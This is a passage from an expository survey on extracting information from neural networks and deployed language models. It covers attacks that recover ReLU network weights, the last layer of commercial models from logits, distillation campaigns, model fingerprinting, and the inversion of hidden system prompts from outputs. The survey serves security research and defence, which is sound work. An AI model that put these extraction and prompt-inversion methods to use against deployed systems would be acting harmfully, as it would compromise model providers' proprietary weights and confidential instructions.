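In their later paper on labels, Carlini and colleagues compare this to a side-channel attack on a cipher, in which a codebreaker learns a value from the middle of the encryption, for example by measuring a chip's power use. At a critical point, the adversary knows that the input to a particular neuron is zero, and can work out that neuron's weights without knowing those of its neighbours. The bombe had a similar advantage, because it could test the rotors without knowing the whole plugboard.

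The argument also shows why choosing the inputs helps so much. The adversary has to compare outputs from just either side of a critical point, but two photographs in an ordinary log are usually so far apart that many neurons switch between them. The adversary therefore needs the actual outputs, often to many decimal places, at inputs no ordinary user would have reason to send.

### Signs and layers

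A change in slope shows where a neuron switches, but not which side it is active on. The adversary cannot simply look for the side where the slope is zero, because other neurons add unknown amounts to the slope on both sides. The active side matters because, as Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues explain in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023), rescaling by a negative number, unlike a positive one, generally changes what the network computes. The adversary therefore has to find one more bit for each neuron. Cryptographers call this bit the neuron's sign, and they call its weights up to an unknown multiple its signature.

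Once the adversary has the signatures and signs for the whole first layer, they can calculate that layer's output for any input. The same reasoning then applies to the remaining network, which has one fewer layer. Carlini and colleagues describe this as peeling off a layer.

Deeper layers are harder to recover. The adversary can choose the network's input but not the input to its fifth layer, which is the output of the fourth and so never contains a negative number. When a fourth-layer neuron is off, the weights leading from it to the fifth layer also have no effect on the output, so one critical point may provide evidence about only some of a neuron's weights. Errors also accumulate with depth. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found ordinary 64-bit arithmetic sufficient for eight hidden layers but expect that much deeper networks may need more precision.

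### Results from numerical outputs

The largest network that Carlini and colleagues recovered in 2020 was a digit classifier with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and one output. It had 100,480 weights, not counting biases. The attack took about three million (2^21.5) queries and less than an hour. For inputs between 0 and 1, the outputs of the copy and the original differed by at most about 2⁻²⁵ (0.00000003). The earlier method by Jagielski and colleagues used 1.2 million queries on a network of the same shape, but its worst-case error was about 34.

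The method also worked on networks with two or three hidden layers, although these were much smaller. The largest had 4,020 weights and took about 370,000 queries. On another network, with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, Rolnick and Kording's method had failed in ten attempts using 33 million queries, while the new method needed about 140,000.

These deeper networks had to be small because, in many layers, the 2020 method had to try every combination of signs. A layer of ten neurons has 1,024 combinations, but a layer of 256 has 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, which is far too many to try. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found ways to determine the signs without this search, in time that grows only polynomially with the number of neurons. They tested them on a network trained to classify small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), with 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million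 weights. Finding all 2,048 signs took 32 minutes on a 256-core computer.

This experiment tested only sign recovery, although some later papers cite it as the extraction of a 1.2-million-weight network. In 2024, Foerster and colleagues combined signature and sign recovery in one complete attack and found that signature recovery took most of the time. Their networks had at most 100 hidden neurons in two layers. According to Carlini and colleagues, Foerster's team recommended guessing the signs of a few difficult neurons by trial and error, which is impractical when there are many.

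*Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) later showed that extraction from numerical outputs could run from start to finish on deeper trained networks. It also revealed problems that had not shown up in small tests. In deep layers, evidence from different neurons can look as if it belongs to one neuron, and some weights may remain partly unknown.

### When the adversary sees only labels

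For several years researchers regarded hiding a classifier's numerical outputs as a defence, because an adversary who sees only "dog" or "car" cannot measure a slope. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) note in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* that all the main earlier papers on numerical outputs had described it that way. Their attack was the first to recover a functionally equivalent ReLU network from labels, up to a constant factor that labels cannot reveal, since doubling every score leaves every label the same. It handled only two-way classifiers, and the work it required grew exponentially with the number of neurons. By Carlini and colleagues' count, none of the networks it recovered had more than four hidden neurons.

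Labels still contain geometric information. As long as no neuron switches on or off, each score is a linear function of the input, so the boundary between "dog" and "car" is flat. The boundary usually bends where a neuron switches, and the bend depends on that neuron's weights. Carlini and colleagues used these bends to design an attack, and calculated that its running time is polynomial. They reported recovering 935,370 weights from a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 neurons in four hidden layers.

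The amount of information in a label does not rule out such an attack. Recovering 935,370 16-bit weights would take at least 4.5 million ten-way labels by the earlier counting argument, which is a practical number of queries for a fast server.

However, the experiment was weaker evidence than the number of weights suggests. Ito, Miura and Todo note in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) that the tests of sign recovery on trained networks read the network's internal states directly, which a real adversary could not do. A later version of the paper added a complete attack using labels alone, but on a network with artificially constructed weights. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues built on the same code in *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026). They call their results "assisted extraction" because their program reads gradients, hidden activations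 and the true weights of earlier layers.

Their results also show why high agreement between a copy and the original is poor evidence that an attack has found the weights. When they stopped the program from using the original weights to find signs, the signs became less accurate, but the finished copy still agreed with the original on most inputs. Agreement ranged from 98.9% to 99.9% on small artificial networks. On two CIFAR-10 classifiers, it was only 56% and 58%, even when the program could use the original weights.

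In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), Ito, Miura and Todo had already questioned whether the label-only attack is polynomial, by examining neurons that are almost always on. To learn about a neuron, the attacker finds inputs where it switches between on and off, and the polynomial estimate assumes that such inputs are reasonably easy to find for every neuron. To see how this can fail, suppose that the number entering a neuron follows a bell curve over random inputs. If its average is five standard deviations above zero, the neuron is off for about one input in 3.5 million. At six standard deviations, that falls to about one in a billion.

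In trained networks with high accuracy, Ito and colleagues found neurons that stayed on or stayed off across many queries. The number of queries needed to make some neurons switch grew exponentially with the network's depth. Neurons that are always off don't affect the attack because they contribute nothing to the next layer, but they show that leaving out always-on neurons causes errors large enough to stop it. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found no always-on neurons in their trained networks, and Carlini and colleagues thought them rare, so how often they occur seems to depend on the network.

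Ito and colleagues also found a way to continue without seeing these neurons switch. The resulting copy matches the original as long as the neurons that seemed permanently on or off stay that way. It might give a wrong answer for an input that switches one of them, but such inputs are extremely rare. The adversary thus gives up exact equivalence for a nearly perfect copy that takes a practical amount of work to extract.

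In 2026 the same researchers carried out what they believe is the first complete attack on trained deep networks that uses only labels. The networks classified handwritten digits or clothing and had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The attack recovered every neuron except those that were always or almost always off. The copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of 100,000 test inputs, which were random numbers from a bell curve rather than pictures. In a separate test on a larger network, with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, the attack found the right sign for 506 of 510 neurons. The complete attacks covered at most 96 hidden neurons, about a ninth of the number in the 2024 experiment, but they didn't require access to the network's internals.

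### Smooth functions and transformer blocks

The slope argument depends on a sharp corner in each neuron's activation function. In 2020 Carlini and colleagues called ReLU the only assumption fundamental to their attack. Most current language models use smoother functions, such as GELU and SiLU. SiLU is z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which has no corner.

Smoothness in itself is not much of an obstacle, however, because SiLU is almost the same as ReLU away from zero. At z = 10 it gives 9.9995 instead of 10, and at z = −10 it gives −0.0005 instead of 0. Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026) showed that an adversary can recover weights and biases from networks whose activation functions have straight lines on both sides of a narrow curved region, including GELU, SiLU, sigmoid and several others. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions* (Qi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) covers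 another group of functions, in some cases using only labels.

Sun, Lei and colleagues (2026) extend the same approach to image networks in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks*. In *Beyond Feedforward Networks*, Wei, Lei and colleagues (2026) extend it to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time.

Transformers have been the main target since the summer of 2026. Several groups began with only the attention layer or only the feed-forward network of a block. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multi-Head Softmax Attention Models* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) studies attention, and *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) studies feed-forward networks inside image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The slope of a smooth neuron changes gradually rather than suddenly, and this curvature also depends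 on the direction of the neuron's weights.

With 8,193 queries, Hasan and Vassilev estimated the directions of all the neurons in a feed-forward network. They scored each estimate from 0 to 1, where 1 means the direction is exactly right. The average was 0.92 for GELU and 0.94 for SiLU. A score of 0.92 corresponds to an error of about 23 degrees, which is much less precise than the ReLU results. But two unrelated directions in the same 64-dimensional space would typically score about 0.1, so the estimates do contain information about the real weights. When they fitted the remaining weights and put the copied network back into the classifier, the classifier gave the same answer as the original for more than 92% of images.

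Many language models use a gated feed-forward network, in which each neuron passes one weighted sum of its inputs through SiLU or GELU and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, tested extraction on such networks with weights from six layers of Qwen, part of a Llama layer and a full-sized layer of Gemma. When the layers ran at high precision, the recovered versions had a median output error below 1%, and for the Qwen layers it was below 0.001%. At the lower precisions common in practice, the median error ranged from 0.3% to 4.6%, and none of the recovered versions matched every stored weight.

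These are trained weights from language models, but the researchers sent inputs straight to the feed-forward network and read its output directly, and a user of a complete model can do neither. Shi and Fu state that working out a block's responses from a model's final output "remains unsolved".

On 3 December 2026, Zheng and colleagues reported the recovery of whole blocks. For the largest, which had 1,049,088 weights, the attack needed between 0.26 and 0.47 queries per weight, depending on the type of feed-forward network. Each query returned 256 numbers, so the adversary received between 67 and 120 numbers per weight, above the expected minimum of one measurement per unknown.

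The precision of the arithmetic made a large difference to the result:

| Number format of the block | Largest relative error in the copy's outputs |
|---|---|
| 64-bit | 0.000000000000002 |
| 32-bit | 0.0000005 |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 0.001 |
| 16-bit (BF16) | 0.008 |

BF16, which developers often use for language models, keeps fewer digits than FP16 but covers a wider range. An error of 0.8% is small for one block, but it could be a problem for an attack that had to recover dozens of blocks one after another. All 72 test runs succeeded, although they used random weights, not trained ones. The experiments with Qwen, Llama and Gemma give some reason to expect that trained feed-forward weights would not be very different, but nobody has yet tested a whole trained block in this way.

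Lin and colleagues went beyond a single block in November 2026. As Zheng and colleagues describe it, Lin's method recovers transformers with several layers when the adversary already knows the rotary position encoding. The method requires access to the final internal vector for every token, before the model converts it into scores. The experiments used small, synthetic models and calculated these vectors with 128-bit numbers. No published attack of this kind has recovered all the weights of a trained language model, though other researchers have recovered the last layer of commercial models with a different method.

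### What the adversary has to know and see

The size of the network is only one way to compare these results. They also differ in what they give the adversary:

| Result | Network | Known beforehand | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | Trained, one hidden layer, 100,480 weights | Architecture | Any real numbers | Exact score |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues, 2023 | Trained, eight hidden layers, signs only | Architecture | Any real numbers | Exact scores |
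| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | Trained, four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons | Architecture | Any real numbers | Label |
| Hasan and Vassilev, 2026 | Trained feed-forward part of a block | Architecture | Any real numbers, sent to that part | That part's output |
| Shi and Fu, 2026 | Trained gated feed-forward part of a block | Architecture and number format | Any real numbers, sent to that part | That part's output |
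| Zheng and colleagues, 2026 | One block with random weights | Architecture | Real numbers within a size limit | The block's output for the last token |
| Lin and colleagues, 2026 | Small synthetic transformers | Position encoding, among other things | Real numbers at any scale | Final internal vectors for all tokens |

Knowing the architecture may be the least important of these assumptions. In the work on unknown ReLU architectures mentioned earlier, Shen and colleagues start by guessing the width of a layer. A wrong guess leaves recognisable traces in later steps, so an adversary can test widths in turn, much as the bombe operators tested rotor orders. This has worked for fairly simple networks. A transformer has more design choices to guess, although developers of open models publish these choices, and many models have similar designs.

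The freedom to send any real numbers is harder to obtain. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as one of 256 whole numbers, which is too coarse to place an input just beside a critical point. Someone typing into a chatbot has even less control, because they can only choose tokens from a fixed vocabulary and the order in which to send them. None of the attacks in the table works with such inputs.

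Attacks depend less on exact outputs than they did in 2020. Work on labels has shown that an adversary can recover small classifiers without seeing scores, and Zheng and colleagues have shown that 16-bit arithmetic does not prevent recovery of a single block. The transformer attacks still require access to internal numbers that a complete model would not normally output.

### Rounding and similar neurons

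Noman and colleagues tested whether returning fewer digits protects ReLU networks from attacks that depend on tiny differences between outputs. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* that rounding disrupted the original attack, but an attack adapted to the rounding still recovered the models.

Hasan and Vassilev found the same with their smooth feed-forward networks. Rounding the outputs or adding random noise made the attack much less accurate when its settings stayed fixed. When they adapted the attack, the average score for the recovered directions returned to 0.92 with rounding and 0.91 with noise, close to the score without any defence. Coarser rounding or stronger noise might protect a model better, but would also make the outputs less useful to honest users.

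Kurian and Aysu proposed a different kind of defence, TraintoDefend, in 2025. It changes the training objective to penalise differences between the weights of selected neurons. Neurons with similar weights should tend to switch together, making it hard for an adversary to tell one neuron's change in slope from another's. The defence adds no overhead when the model is in use, and protecting the first layer could be enough because attacks work from that layer onwards. In their tests, existing attacks failed to extract the protected networks within 48 hours.

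Wu and colleagues describe TraintoDefend as the only defence that researchers still believed effective against this kind of attack. They tested it on six small digit classifiers. The existing attack recovered none of the signatures in the protected layer, but an adapted attack recovered all of them, with a relative error of at most 0.0000002. Neurons with similar weights do not necessarily switch together, and the existing attack had failed for a different reason.

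The experiment tested the protected layer and did not measure recovery of complete networks. It also assumed that the adversary could send unlimited queries and see exact outputs. Wu and colleagues left out defences that operate while a model is in use, such as limiting queries, filtering unusual inputs or monitoring for suspicious access patterns. A company that runs a model on its own servers can use all three.

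## What do deployed language models reveal about their weights?

Researchers have recovered the last layer of two commercial language models, but no published attack has recovered the earlier layers. Customers can send a commercial model only tokens and get back text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely tokens.

### Why the logits expose the last layer

A language model condenses what it has computed about a prompt into a list of d numbers, called the hidden vector h. The number d is the model's width. The last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to produce the logits:

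ℓ = W·h.

The vocabulary is usually much larger than the width. The first LLaMA models, for example, had vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and widths from 4,096 to 8,192, so each list of 32,000 logits contained at most 8,192 independent numbers.

Suppose a model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens, A to E. An observer sees the logits for three prompts but not the weights:

| Token | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Real row of W | Observer's version |
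|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 8 | 0 | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B | 4 | −3 | 5 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| C | 10 | 5 | 5 | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| D | 2 | 11 | −5 | (2, −1) | (1, −1) |
| E | 8 | −6 | 10 | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |

For every prompt, C = A + B, D = A − B and E = 2B. Two logits determine the other three, so the observer can conclude that the width is 2. The logits for any new prompt are therefore a weighted sum of those for the first two. The logits for prompt 3, for instance, are 0.8 times those for prompt 1 minus 0.6 times those for prompt 2.

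The same rules give the observer a working last layer, by treating the scores of A and B as if they were the hidden vector. For prompt 1, the real hidden vector is (3, 4) and the observer's is (6, 4), but both versions produce the same five logits. In general, for any invertible d × d matrix G,

W·h = (WG)·(G⁻¹h),

so the logits cannot distinguish W from WG. Mathematicians call this a change of basis. In the example, four of the ten numbers in W depend on this arbitrary choice and the logits fix the other six. In a real model the arbitrary share is much smaller. It is about 1% of the last layer in Pythia 70M, a small open model with 50,304 tokens and a width of 512.

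Researchers have known about this restriction on the logits since at least 2018. In March 2024, two groups independently used it to measure commercial models: Carlini, Paleka and colleagues in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, and Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

Real logits contain rounding errors, so the rules hold only approximately, but the pattern is still clear. When Carlini and colleagues collected logits from an open model with a width of 2,048, each new prompt added an independent direction until there were about 2,048, and later prompts added only rounding noise. They found the width to within one or two for five of the six open models they tested. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they measured 757 instead of 768 because the model in effect uses only 757 of its dimensions.

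These tests used random prompts. The calculation needs varied prompts, but it doesn't need inputs chosen to fall near a neuron's switching point, as the attacks on ReLU networks do. A log of other people's prompts would probably be enough if it included all the logits. This makes the last layer the part of a large model that comes closest to being open to a known-plaintext attack. However, the calculation uses the exact scores of thousands of tokens, which nobody could have predicted and which ordinary conversation logs don't contain.

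### What the two groups recovered

No commercial service that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned complete logits. Both groups had to reconstruct them from the limited information that the interfaces did provide, which accounts for much of the cost. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini's group studied five of its models:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
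|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers recovered the whole layer only for ada and babbage. After allowing for the change of basis, they found a typical error per weight of 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage, compared with about 0.02 for random weights in their tests on open models. They then deleted the data.

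Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 outputs from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo for less than $1,000. They measured its width as between 4,600 and 4,650 but guessed that the true figure was 4,096, because developers often choose powers of two and any corrupted outputs would have made the model look wider than it was. They also guessed that the model used about 7 billion weights at a time, because most known models of that width do. The argument from powers of two is not strong, since babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, which is not a power of two. The safer conclusion is that the model was no wider than about 4,650.

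Carlini's group told the affected companies about the attack before publishing, and OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive. Providers could remove the setting that lets developers make chosen tokens more or less likely, but developers use it to block unwanted words. Providers could also add noise to the logits, though this can make the logits less useful, or disguise the model's width. The researchers made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide instead of 768 by adding random dimensions too weak to affect its answers noticeably.

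Finlayson and colleagues argued that providers did not need to stop the leak. They thought that knowing a model's width would not help a competitor build a better one, and that customers could use the same measurements to check which model a provider was running.

### Signatures in the outputs

Such checks are possible because each model's logits stay within a d-dimensional space set by its last layer. Finlayson and colleagues took an output from one saved version of Pythia 70M and found that it lay only in that version's space, not in those of the versions saved just before and after it. An auditor could use this to detect an unannounced change. If the logits for a prompt change but the space stays the same, the provider has probably left the last layer unchanged and altered something else, such as a hidden instruction.

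However, anyone who works out this space can invent logits that lie in it. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, describe a signature that is harder to fake. Nearly all current language models normalise the hidden vector before the last layer, which gives it a fixed length. In the example above, every hidden vector has length 5, so the logits of A and B always satisfy

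(A/2)² + B² = 25.

This is the equation of an ellipse. The observer could also use its shape to find the factor of 2 that distinguishes the real weights from the observer's version. In a real model, knowing the ellipse would roughly halve the number of arbitrary quantities in the last layer, leaving only rotations and reflections of the hidden vector undetermined.

The ellipse in a real model has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and finding it takes a lot of money and computing time. At September 2025 prices, the researchers estimated that collecting enough outputs would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion weights priced like GPT-4 Turbo. The computing time for the next step grows with the sixth power of the model's width, so doubling the width makes it 64 times longer. The researchers found the ellipse for a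 model with one million weights and a width of 64, but extrapolated that a 70-billion-weight model would take thousands of years on 64 processors.

One proposal is to use the ellipse as the secret key of a message authentication code. A trusted third party who knew the ellipse could check whether a disputed output came from the provider's model. The scheme falls well short of cryptographic security, because the work needed to find the ellipse and forge an output grows only as a fixed power of the model's width.

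Even the order in which a model ranks its tokens can identify it. The five-token model above can produce only 10 of the 120 possible orders. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) recorded 100 complete rankings from Pythia 70M, then gave the model one more training step, which changed no weight by more than about 0.00012. The updated model could not have produced any of the 100 rankings. They also proved that constructing a matrix to fit a given set of rankings is NP-hard.

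Token rankings reveal an approximate version of the last layer, even though they contain no probabilities. Researchers had assumed that hiding the probabilities would prevent this. The approximation was far too rough to reproduce the signature, and showing only the top of each ranking made it worse. With fewer than about 16,000 of Pythia 70M's 50,304 tokens, the last layer of a sister model trained on slightly different data resembled the original more closely than the recovered layer did.

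### What providers show in 2026

In their 2025 paper, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still gave access to token probabilities, and only for a handful of models. By June 2026, they wrote, such access had become "increasingly rare".

OpenAI's documentation, *Create chat completion*, covers GPT-6 models and warns that the available settings differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users reported that GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 returned some probabilities when reasoning was switched off. Requests for more than one candidate token often failed on the newer models, although one user later obtained 20 from GPT-5.4.

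Twenty probabilities are far fewer than the thousands of scores that the 2024 measurements used for each prompt. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover complete outputs once a provider removed the setting for adjusting token scores. The 2024 measurements also describe models that OpenAI is retiring. It scheduled gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 to shut down on 28 September 2026 and the version that Finlayson's group measured to shut down on 23 October.

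### What stays hidden

The last layer contains a small share of a large model's weights. In the smallest LLaMA model it has 4,096 × 32,000 weights, or about 131 million out of 7 billion, roughly 2%. In the 65-billion-weight version it has about 0.4%. The other layers compute the hidden vector and contain nearly everything the model has learned about how to answer a prompt.

Recovering W, the last layer, does not make the inner layers easy to find. At Bletchley Park, by contrast, a correct rotor setting from the bombe let the operators work out the plugboard within a few steps. The last layer is a single multiplication whose results an observer can sometimes see directly, whereas the effects of an inner layer pass through many non-linear steps before they reach the output. Carlini and colleagues saw "no obvious methodology" for going beyond one layer.

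"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" (2024) lists five reasons why the attacks on ReLU networks did not carry over to commercial models. These models took tokens as inputs, used other activation functions, contained parts such as attention that the attacks could not handle, were far larger, and gave outputs with limited precision. The 2026 experiments on single transformer blocks have overcome several of these obstacles, but only with direct access to a block's inputs and outputs.

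In a complete model, the earlier layers determine a block's input. A user can influence this input only by choosing tokens, so many of the inputs that the attacks need may be impossible to produce. The later layers transform the block's output and mix it with other information, and Shi and Fu left open the problem of reversing this.

The size of deployed models also makes recovering their weights harder. Zheng and colleagues recovered a complete transformer block, with both attention and a feed-forward network, but a model with 70 billion weights has about 67,000 times as many weights as that block. Researchers have recovered larger feed-forward networks, but only in isolation from the rest of their blocks.

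Attackers still cannot recover the exact stored weights, even for the last layer. Providers often store each weight in 4 or 8 bits, and Carlini and colleagues point out that this could in principle determine the change of basis. Among the infinitely many matrices that produce the same logits, probably only one contains only numbers the format allows. But finding it is NP-hard in general, and they did not attempt it.

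### Copying behaviour without the weights

A competitor who wants a model's abilities does not need its weights. In distillation, a developer collects a teacher model's answers to many prompts and trains a student model to make the same answers more likely. The student has its own weights, usually from earlier training on other text, and can differ from the teacher in size and architecture.

An answer's value for distillation is almost unrelated to what it reveals about the weights. If every strong model would solve a mathematics problem in the same way, the solution doesn't help identify which of them wrote it, but a weaker model could still learn a method from it. Predictable outputs can therefore be good training material even though they are nearly useless for finding weights.

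Distillation also works with text alone, so a provider can't prevent it by hiding all probabilities. Hiding the model's intermediate reasoning is a more relevant defence, because a student model can learn more from worked steps than from a final answer.

### The accusations against Chinese companies

In April 2026 the White House accused foreign companies, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar accusations earlier in the year against firms including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The White House memo, which Lawfare quotes, described tens of thousands of proxy accounts that helped the companies avoid detection.

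In September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI set out the US government's case in more detail in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

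The agencies accuse the companies of extracting "functionalities and capabilities", such as reasoning, software engineering and legal work. The accusation is of copying behaviour, not recovering weights. A few billion tokens would also be far too few to recover hundreds of billions of weights, given the earlier minimum of roughly one token per weight.

The agencies acknowledge that distillation is a legitimate and useful research method, but they object to its scale and to companies getting around regional restrictions and breaking the providers' terms of use.

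It is less clear how much distillation explains. The agencies call it the core of the six companies' development strategy and say it makes training a leading model much faster and cheaper. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring the distillation data. They say Chinese developers adopted the strategy to try to close the gap with American models.

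Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in April that the copies do not reproduce the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). This is compatible with the agencies' view, since a student model could gain a great deal from a teacher model and still be weaker.

The number of tokens a company collected doesn't show how much its model improved from training on them. Training the same model with and without the distilled answers would give better evidence, but only the developers could do that at full scale. Some details in the advisory are also hard to interpret. The agencies list GPT-5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI dates the first version of GPT-5 to August 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1. GPT-5 could have contributed only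 to later versions.

The agencies recommend that American companies look for unusual patterns of use, share information about suspicious accounts, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altered answers could make a student model worse, but they would also harm any customer the provider wrongly suspected.

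## When is the secret small enough for a crib to settle it?

Some secrets about a deployed model are much smaller than its weights. For example, a customer may only want to know which of a few dozen models a service is running. The customer can ask the service and each candidate model the same questions and compare the answers. The codebreakers at Bletchley Park used cribs in much the same way, to pick one Enigma setting from a known list.

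The five conditions that made their method work hold to different degrees for different secrets:

| Secret | Known machine | Finite list | Testable in parts | Wrong guesses fail outright | One secret behind many outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model a service runs | Yes | Yes, if the model is on it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hidden instructions to a model | If the model is known | Yes, but too long to search | Partly | No | Often |
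| Random seed for choosing tokens | Yes | Yes | No | Nearly | Yes |
| Private changes to a public model | Except for the changes | No | Sometimes | No | Yes |
| Transform that hides inputs | Yes | Only with a key | Without a key | Only with a key | Yes |

### Identifying a model

Asking a model its name is an unreliable way to identify it. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) found that few models could give their own name and that some gave another model's. SOLAR-10.7B, for example, answered that it was GPT-3. Such mistakes usually happen because developers trained the model on text from other companies' models.

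The researchers therefore looked for questions that different models answer differently, but each model answers in much the same way whatever instructions and settings a developer has given it. Houlsby and colleagues used a similar rule to choose informative examples. The researchers settled on eight questions and trained a small neural network to recognise 42 models from their answers.

The network identified the right model 95.3% of the time in tests with instructions that were not in its training data, compared with 2.4% for random guessing. Three questions were enough for 90% accuracy. The network did not need access to the hidden instructions. The secret is small because identifying one of 42 equally likely models takes only 5.4 bits of information, compared with about 67 for an Enigma key.

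The eight questions were unusual, but the researchers also identified models accurately from ordinary requests, such as rewriting a sentence, when they used more of them. A log of other people's conversations might therefore be enough to identify a model.

The method can only identify models on its list, and it can confuse close relatives. Accuracy fell to 81% for models that the researchers left out of training and added to the list afterwards. For Llama 3 70B it was about 85% even with training, mainly because the network confused the model with other developers' modified versions of it. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reports a harder test, in which the same method was used to trace 22 suspect models to their parent models. It ranked the right parent first for only five and in the top three for 11.

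### Checking an advertised model

Often there is only one candidate to test, the model that the provider advertises. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for this case. The customer collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then measures how often two answers match at each position. If the models are the same, answers from different sources should match about as often as answers from the same source.

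Suppose the trusted copy answers a question with "heads" half the time and "tails" half the time, but the service answers "heads" 90% of the time. Two answers from the copy match with probability 0.5, two from the service with probability 0.82, and one from each with probability 0.5. The test adds the first two numbers and subtracts twice the third:

0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32.

Identical models would give zero, apart from chance variation.

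With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median 77% chance of detecting changes such as storing the weights in fewer bits or adding a watermark to the text. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial versions of Llama models from nine companies, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Eleven of the versions gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published.

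The test detects a difference but not its cause. A provider might have compressed the weights to save money, changed a setting or made a mistake. Some services differed from the published weights more than an entirely different model would have.

Both methods are useful for checking unofficial resellers, which offer access to commercial models at lower prices or in countries that the developers do not serve. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checked eight models at each of three resellers. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers looked more like those of a different model. For instance, two resellers' versions of GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

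The researchers also tested both methods on services they had set up themselves, so they knew which model each one ran. The fingerprinting method from *LLMmap* wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutions. The statistical test wrongly flagged about 5% and missed 19%. They conclude that a match is evidence of a model's identity but does not prove it.

Even a correct identification would not show that a service works properly. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, yet their accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% for Google's own service, and the experiment does not show why.

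### Inferring hidden instructions

Many applications put the developer's instructions, called a system prompt, before each user's message. If the model's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token prompts, far more than Enigma's 10²⁰ settings. Most of those prompts would be nonsense, so researchers train a second model to guess likely prompts from the first model's outputs.

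Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, used only Llama 2 7B's next-token probabilities to recover 27% of the test prompts word for word. These probabilities contain traces of the whole prompt. When the researchers replaced one word with a synonym, the probabilities still differed slightly many words later, mostly for tokens the model was unlikely to choose.

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, improved on Morris's method by using the probabilities from many successive tokens. They recovered 51% of prompts exactly for the chat version of Llama 2, compared with 23% for Morris's method. For the newer Llama 3 Instruct, they recovered 33%.

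Output text without probabilities usually reveals a prompt's meaning but not its exact words. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) used 64 answers to reconstruct each hidden prompt. For the Llama 2 chat model, 21% of the reconstructions were exact, but GPT-4o judged that 83% would produce answers similar to the originals. On two other collections of prompts, almost none of the reconstructions were exact. For 29 real system prompts from OpenAI's app store, GPT-4o judged about two-thirds of the reconstructions similar in effect.

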